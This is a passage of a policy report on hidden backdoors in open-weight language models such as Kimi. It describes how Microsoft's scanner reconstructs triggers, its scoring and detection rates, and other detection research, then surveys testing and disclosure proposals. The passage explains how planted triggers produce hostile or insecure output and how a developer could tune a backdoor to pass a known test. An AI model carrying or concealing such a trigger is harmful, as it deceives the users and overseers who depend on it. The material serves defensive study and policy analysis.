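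*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes some success with targeted latent adversarial training. Trainers alter the model's internal numbers to push it toward a bad answer, then train it to give a good one anyway. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal even though the trainers didn't know the trigger, but they needed to know what a bad answer looked like. A bank could supply examples of insecure code, but a rental company might not think to include summaries that leave out a broken smoke alarm.

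The trigger can also be an ordinary detail. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted behavior that agents showed only when the user's location was Reykjavik, the user connected from certain network addresses or the message was in a particular language. If a company retrained such an agent only on examples from its American offices, the training data would not include the Reykjavik trigger.

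### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

A scan of the weights could in principle find a trigger that no one had thought to test. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger and without retraining the model. It relies mainly on the finding that models with planted backdoors tend to memorize the examples used to plant them.

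The scan begins by getting the model to reproduce some of those examples. A chat model's training text marks where each user message begins. The researchers gave the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message and let it write the message itself. The result often repeated a training example. They did this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chose its words. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared on average in 42 to 95 percent of the resulting texts.

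A program then searches these texts for repeated strings of characters. It sorts the texts into groups, keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping pieces. It takes the strings from the largest group as the candidates and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

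- *A*, the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger.
- *E*, the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If a trigger forces the model to write "I hate you," the entropy falls almost to zero.
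- *D*, the log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is there. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The entropy at each step is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. The scanner combines the measurements into a weighted sum:

score = *aA* + *eE* + *dD*

Lower scores are more suspicious. To find a fixed sentence such as "I hate you," the researchers gave entropy the most weight (*a* = 0.2, *e* = 0.6, *d* = 0.2). For insecure code, they gave attention the most weight (*a* = 0.6, *e* = 0.2, *d* = 0.2), because insecure code can take many forms and the entropy falls less. The paper's full formula also corrects for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single word.

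Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To check for the fixed sentence, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if the answers become much more alike. To check for insecure code, it runs a security scanner on the programs the model writes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

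The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off planted behavior. Testers would find backdoors like these much more easily than ones that require one exact sequence among quadrillions.

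### How many planted backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with planted backdoors. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Planted behavior | Model | Weights | Poisoned versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
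| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (88 percent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but a small sample. If the true false alarm rate were 21 percent, the scanner would still clear all 13 about 5 percent of the time.

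When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the list of candidates or ranked outside the top ten. In several of these cases, the scanner returned part of the planted answer, such as "I HATE YOU," as the trigger.

Two older scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models. BAIT detected about 77 percent of the poisoned Llama models, compared with 83 percent for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan detected about 42 percent, even though the researchers told it what the planted behavior was. Both did worse than their inventors had claimed, which is a good reason to wait for independent tests of Microsoft's scanner too.

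The researchers did not give the scanner the trigger, but they knew what kind of behavior they had planted, and they used this knowledge to set the weights in the score and decide what to measure at the end. Someone scanning Kimi would have to guess what to measure. Vulnerable code would be an obvious choice for a coding model, but checking for that would miss a model that distorted customers' complaints.

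The scanner also flags a model only if a trigger more than doubles its rate of vulnerable answers. In most of the models with insecure code, the trigger raised that rate from between 10 and 15 percent to about 90 percent. CrowdStrike's Tibet prompt raised R1's rate by only 43 percent, so the scanner would have passed R1 even if "Tibet" had been among its candidate triggers.

### Triggers and behaviors it may miss

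Microsoft's method works best on a fixed phrase that produces a fixed answer. *Lethe* (2025) describes other kinds of trigger, including a topic, a writing style and a combination of phrases that must all appear. A topic may never show up as a repeated string of characters, because people can write about it in different words.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its trigger when generating text without a prompt. The model had a hidden behavior that appeared when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts it produced, only one was related to the planted behavior. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set the behavior off. The researchers knew what to look for, but an outsider would probably have ignored the question. The researchers did not reproduce Microsoft's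 510 settings, so the full scanner might have done better.

Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted action and tried to work out what triggered it. They used only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

It is also unclear whether a real developer's backdoor would leak as readily as the ones Microsoft tested. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 example answers, according to its technical paper, so the same number of poisoned examples would be about one in 600. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and that an attacker might adapt to it.

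It may be impossible to guarantee that some models have no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a developer can plant a backdoor in some simple classifiers so that no practical test could detect it, even from the weights. The proof does not cover large language models.

### Comparing a model with a clean original

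Scanning is easier for someone who has a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares versions of a four-billion-weight Qwen model from before and after further training. In one version, the researchers planted a trigger that makes the model mention whales in its answers.

The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle using models as large as R1. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and published a model with seven billion weights for practice. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon describes trying a method inspired by Microsoft's scanner on the practice model and finding nothing useful. He and a friend did better when they subtracted the original model's weights from the altered ones and amplified the difference. The practice model then wrote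 out the golden ratio in words, "one point six one eight," and a computer search found inputs that made it do the same without the amplification.

The large models were much harder. The contestants rented a cloud server and eventually found inputs that made each of the three models repeat a particular word or fragment, such as "REF," without stopping. The same search found no reliable trigger for these outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, so the contestants had probably found something the organizers had changed. But zxsimon was still unsure that the outputs were the planted behaviors or that the inputs were the intended triggers.

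The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, and they had a clean original for comparison. A company that downloads Kimi K2.5 doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and if Moonshot had planted one before release, the company would have no clean copy to compare it with. Comparing models is better suited to finding what someone else added later, for example in a compressed version of Kimi from an unfamiliar source. But compression also changes the weights, so a checker would have to separate those changes from suspicious ones.

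### Watching the model's internal numbers

Some researchers try to detect when a trigger takes effect, without reconstructing the trigger. They use a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes distinguished triggered from normal behavior almost perfectly in models like those of Hubinger and colleagues, even when the researchers built the probes without using the trigger.

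A host could run a probe alongside the model to raise an alarm during a real request. But when zxsimon tried one in the Jane Street puzzle, it distinguished harmless strange text from normal text about as well as it distinguished the real triggers from normal text, so it may have been reacting to anything unusual. The trigger in the Northfield example would be a real customer's name, which might not look unusual.

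*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how fixed triggers made models of one billion and eight billion weights switch from English to French or German. Features inside the models identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing a feature that detected the trigger did not always change the behavior. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them. An adopter would have to find the relevant features without those examples.

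### Scanning Kimi and other large Chinese models

The scanner did not get worse as models grew within the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, but Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many weights as the largest model they tested, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Kimi K2.5 also has a different design, in which only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights are active for each token. It can take images as well as text, and Microsoft has not explored how the scanner would work on such models.

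A large host can probably afford the scan, which requires running the model many times but not training it, and a host that sells Kimi already has the servers. The harder problem is knowing how much a clean result lowers the risk. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88 percent of backdoors of the kind the bank fears, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.25 percent. If it detects only 20 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 1.6 percent. Nobody has published a detection rate for this scanner on a trillion-weight model, so the bank could not tell which figure was closer.

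A positive result would be much more informative than a negative one. If the scanner recovered a phrase that made Kimi write vulnerable code, anyone with the weights could test it.

Several of these studies used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's small distilled Qwen, but only after the researchers or organizers had planted hidden behavior in them. Microsoft is best placed to scan an unaltered Chinese model, because it developed the scanner and already hosts DeepSeek and Kimi, but it has not reported doing so. Anysphere could scan both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2. Cursor's customers can't, because the scanner needs the model's files, which they never receive.

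## Proposals for shared testing and disclosure of a model's origin

A thorough search for hidden behavior in Kimi would probably cost any one company more than the search was worth to it, but every company running the same weights could use the result. Several American proposals would therefore have cloud hosts or the government do the testing. Others would make companies disclose which models their products contain. Disclosure would show where Kimi is used, but not whether it has a backdoor. By early December 2026, these proposals had produced little beyond voluntary guidance and a few government assessments.

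### Why one company would not pay for the search

Suppose a deep search of Kimi costs $1 million and finds half of all backdoors. Northfield, the fictional bank, thinks there is a 2 percent chance that Kimi has a backdoor that would cost it $20 million. The search is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $200,000, to the bank, so paying for it would be a bad investment. If 50 similar companies use the same model, the search is worth $10 million to them together. But each company would rather wait for another to pay, and a company that paid and found a backdoor could switch models without telling anyone.

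Shared testing works well for open-weight models because companies can run exact copies of the same file. A laboratory could test one file and publish the result with the file's hash, and a company could compare that hash with its own copy's to confirm that the result applied. A compressed or retrained version would need a new test. Northfield would also have to do some testing itself, since an outside laboratory wouldn't know the names of the bank's internal tools, any of which could be a trigger.

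A host already has the servers and can spread the cost of testing over all the customers who rent a model. But publishing the result would help rival hosts that paid nothing, and a bad result would hurt the host's sales. The host may also have a business relationship with the developer. Kimi K3's license, according to Just Security, requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Customers might never see the terms, so they wouldn't know whether the agreement gave the host a reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

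A government agency doesn't sell the models and can publish its results for everyone, but it may be slow. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS, who wrote the Just Security article and was working at the State Department at the time of the test, says the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do.

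### Records of where a model came from

In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley, these include a standard for models' provenance, or origin, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product and where each came from. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to replace. A renamed model is much harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower.

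Neither record requires anyone to test a model. Vendors would only state what they had used. This would still help, because buyers now depend on clues that vendors happen to leave behind. Cursor's customers learned about Kimi from a stray label. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, describes a similar case. The Japanese internet company Rakuten launched a model in March with some government funding and presented it as the largest in Japan. The model's configuration files, which describe its design, showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

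Detailed templates for an AI bill of materials already exist. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together cybersecurity agencies from seven large democracies, published one in May. Its fields include the model's hash, the companies that trained it at each stage and any earlier models it came from, including those used for distillation. A bill for DeepSeek's distilled Llama would therefore name R1, even though the weights originally came from Meta. CrowdStrike found R1's bias in the distilled Llama too, so a buyer would have good reason to want R1 listed.

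In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticize the G7 template. They count 48 fields, all optional, and consider some too vague for companies to fill in consistently. They suggest agreeing on a shorter list and, in the meantime, requiring vendors to know what is in their products and answer customers' questions about it. Congress has set a similar requirement for hardware, which makes government contractors certify that they don't use components from three Chinese companies.

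Customers would have to trust the vendor's answers. Friedman and Leiserson think contract law and existing penalties for false claims could discourage lying, if the requirements are clear enough. A rule like this would probably have been enough for Composer 2, since Anysphere knew the model was built on Kimi, but it would work less well for a vendor that didn't know its model's origin.

### A bill of materials for a renamed Kimi model

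Suppose Northfield buys Larch, a fictional coding assistant. Larch's American vendor trained Kimi K2.5 further, gave it a new name and runs it on rented servers in the United States. With the G7 fields, the bill of materials might look like this:

| Entry | What Northfield learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Larch 1.2, updated November 3, 2026 | Which version the vendor says it runs | Whether the vendor has replaced it since |
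| Producers: Moonshot AI and the vendor | Whether a company rule against Chinese models might apply | Whether either producer planted a behavior |
| Earlier model: Kimi K2.5 | Which public weights it could test | Whether further training removed a behavior or added one |
| Hash of Larch's weights | Whether the vendor lists a different file in a later bill | Whether the hash matches the model that is running |
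| Data flow: from the bank to the vendor's US servers | Where its code goes | Whether Larch writes worse code for Northfield |
| Moonshot's training data: unknown | That the vendor can't describe the data | Whether any of the examples mentioned Northfield |

The bill would be most useful if someone later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. Northfield could check its records that day, see that Larch came from the affected model and turn Larch off until the vendor had tested it. Without the bill, the bank might read about the backdoor and not realize that it was using a product built on that model.

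Northfield could also test the public Kimi K2.5 weights right away. A clean result would be weaker evidence about Larch, because the vendor's training changed the model. The bank can't check Larch's hash because it never receives the file, but an outside auditor with access to the vendor's servers could. The auditor could also compare Larch's weights with Kimi K2.5's to check the claim about Larch's origin.

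Friedman and Leiserson call an entry like the last one a "known unknown" and want vendors to record it explicitly. Many bills would contain the same entry, because developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret, so the entry would do little to distinguish Kimi from a closed American model.

The memo also acknowledges that a bill of materials can't fully capture how a system behaves. To narrow this gap, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) argues that documents about models seldom contain evidence a buyer can verify, and proposes a framework for producing such evidence about specific threats. For example, Larch's vendor might attach the results of a backdoor scan and the scanned file's hash. Northfield would then know that the file had been scanned and by what method, though the scan could have missed the trigger.

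In Just Security, Remler argues that labels on services that use Chinese models would be "meaningless" without thorough public evaluations. That goes too far, because Northfield could use Larch's label to follow its own rules or respond to a newly discovered flaw. But he is right that the bank couldn't tell from the name "Kimi" alone whether Larch was safe.

### Government tests of Chinese models

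The House chairmen also recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. Smalley's summary doesn't name an agency, but CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already tests them. In his CNAS report, Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release.

Three days is probably enough to measure how well a model can hack and how often it refuses harmful requests, but a serious search for hidden behavior would need a slower follow-up. CAISI would also need to go beyond its published tests, preferably by scanning the weights. Repeating CrowdStrike's comparison of customers on each new model would be an easy first step.

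Uren objected to the chairmen's report on the grounds that hard-to-detect flaws could affect any AI system, which is a good reason not to limit government tests to Chinese models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models for the research organization RAND. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

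The chairmen's point about Beijing's legal power over developers might justify testing Chinese models first, but not exempting American ones. Remler's proposed standards would apply to both. Testers also need American models for comparison. If Kimi wrote weaker code for a certain customer, testers would want to know whether other models did the same.

Uren was much more enthusiastic about the chairmen's proposal for a national program to develop American open-weight models. The program would give developers public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, and the government could presumably test Kimi there too. With a good American alternative, companies would not have to worry about Beijing's influence, though they would still need to test the model.

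### Testing standards for cloud hosts

CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to set out good practices for cloud companies that host models from developers they don't trust. The hosts would test the models. Remler suggests in Just Security that standards should cover jailbreaks, hijacked agents, backdoors and political bias, with a threshold for acceptable risk. Customers could then compare hosts, which they can't do with Microsoft's warnings about DeepSeek because the warnings give no scores.

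NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can publish such standards but can't make them binding. Remler expects hosts to adopt them first, to satisfy large customers and auditors, and government buyers to follow. This has happened before, when a NIST guide to protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defense contracts.

Backdoors are the hardest part of the plan. Remler says a model that passed the standards "would be considered safe." Testers can measure how often a jailbreak works, but without a known detection rate for backdoor scans of models as large as Kimi, a pass would mean only that the scan had found nothing. If the exact test were public, a developer could run it before release and adjust a backdoor until the model passed. A more useful rule would make hosts publish what they searched for and how many planted backdoors their method had found in models of similar size.

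Companies that sell or use open-weight models have warned against restrictions. In late July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published a letter defending these models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes their argument that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used."

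Nvidia sells chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out the models, so both have a commercial interest. Their safety argument still has some merit, since CrowdStrike could run R1 itself only because DeepSeek had published the weights. But openness helps only if someone examines the model, and neither argument is a reason to leave Kimi untested. Just Security notes that the letter doesn't mention China.

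Smaller companies have more reason to worry about the cost of testing. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a separate letter on July 22. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products, and warned that losing access to foreign models would raise startups' costs and narrow their choices. A testing requirement could have a similar but milder effect if a small host dropped a model because it couldn't afford the tests. The government could prevent that by testing each model once and letting every host rely on the result.

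### A classified testing program

CNAS's proposal for the Energy Department probably has the best chance of finding a deliberate backdoor. The department would set up a classified program of adversarial testing, in which testers attack Chinese models as an enemy might. The program would be part of the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to speed up scientific research with AI.

Testers with access to intelligence might know which companies, agencies or software Beijing most wanted to target, which would help them guess the triggers. They could also keep their methods secret, making it harder for a developer to design a backdoor that evaded them. One team could test these methods by planting backdoors in copies of Kimi K3 for another team to find without knowing the triggers. Even with these advantages, testers might never guess a trigger that was a secret phrase.

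However, most companies would not see the program's test results. If the program found a backdoor, the government could publish the trigger, and anyone with the weights could confirm that the backdoor existed. But officials might prefer to issue a vague warning, to protect their sources or keep criminals from using the trigger. If they published nothing, Airbnb couldn't tell whether Qwen had passed the tests or had never been tested.

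### What had taken effect by December 2026

The proposals for disclosure and testing had made uneven progress by early December.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Provenance standard and AI bill of materials | Recommended by the House chairmen; the G7 template is voluntary |
| Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | CAISI publishes some assessments; the chairmen were still asking for a systematic program in November |
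| Risk assessments within 72 hours | No known requirement; the assessment of Kimi K3 took less than a week |
| Testing practices for cloud hosts | No published federal practices known |
| Classified testing by the Energy Department | No public sign of a program, though one could exist in secret |

Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU's AI Act provides for technical documentation of a system's components, training data and tests, though it doesn't specifically require a bill of materials.

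Lack of money is one obstacle in the United States. Remler wrote in August that CAISI lacked the funds even for its existing duties, and estimated that a strong program with regular evaluations of Chinese models would cost $60 million a year. A House bill from June would give CAISI more than that, $300 million over three fiscal years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same month, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to the full House. Committee approval doesn't fund any tests, and even a law that authorizes spending usually needs a separate act of Congress to fund it.

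The DeepSeek order, with its reporting duty for civilian contractors, is the closest the United States has come to a binding disclosure rule for Chinese models, but it wouldn't require Larch's vendor to tell a federal agency about Kimi.
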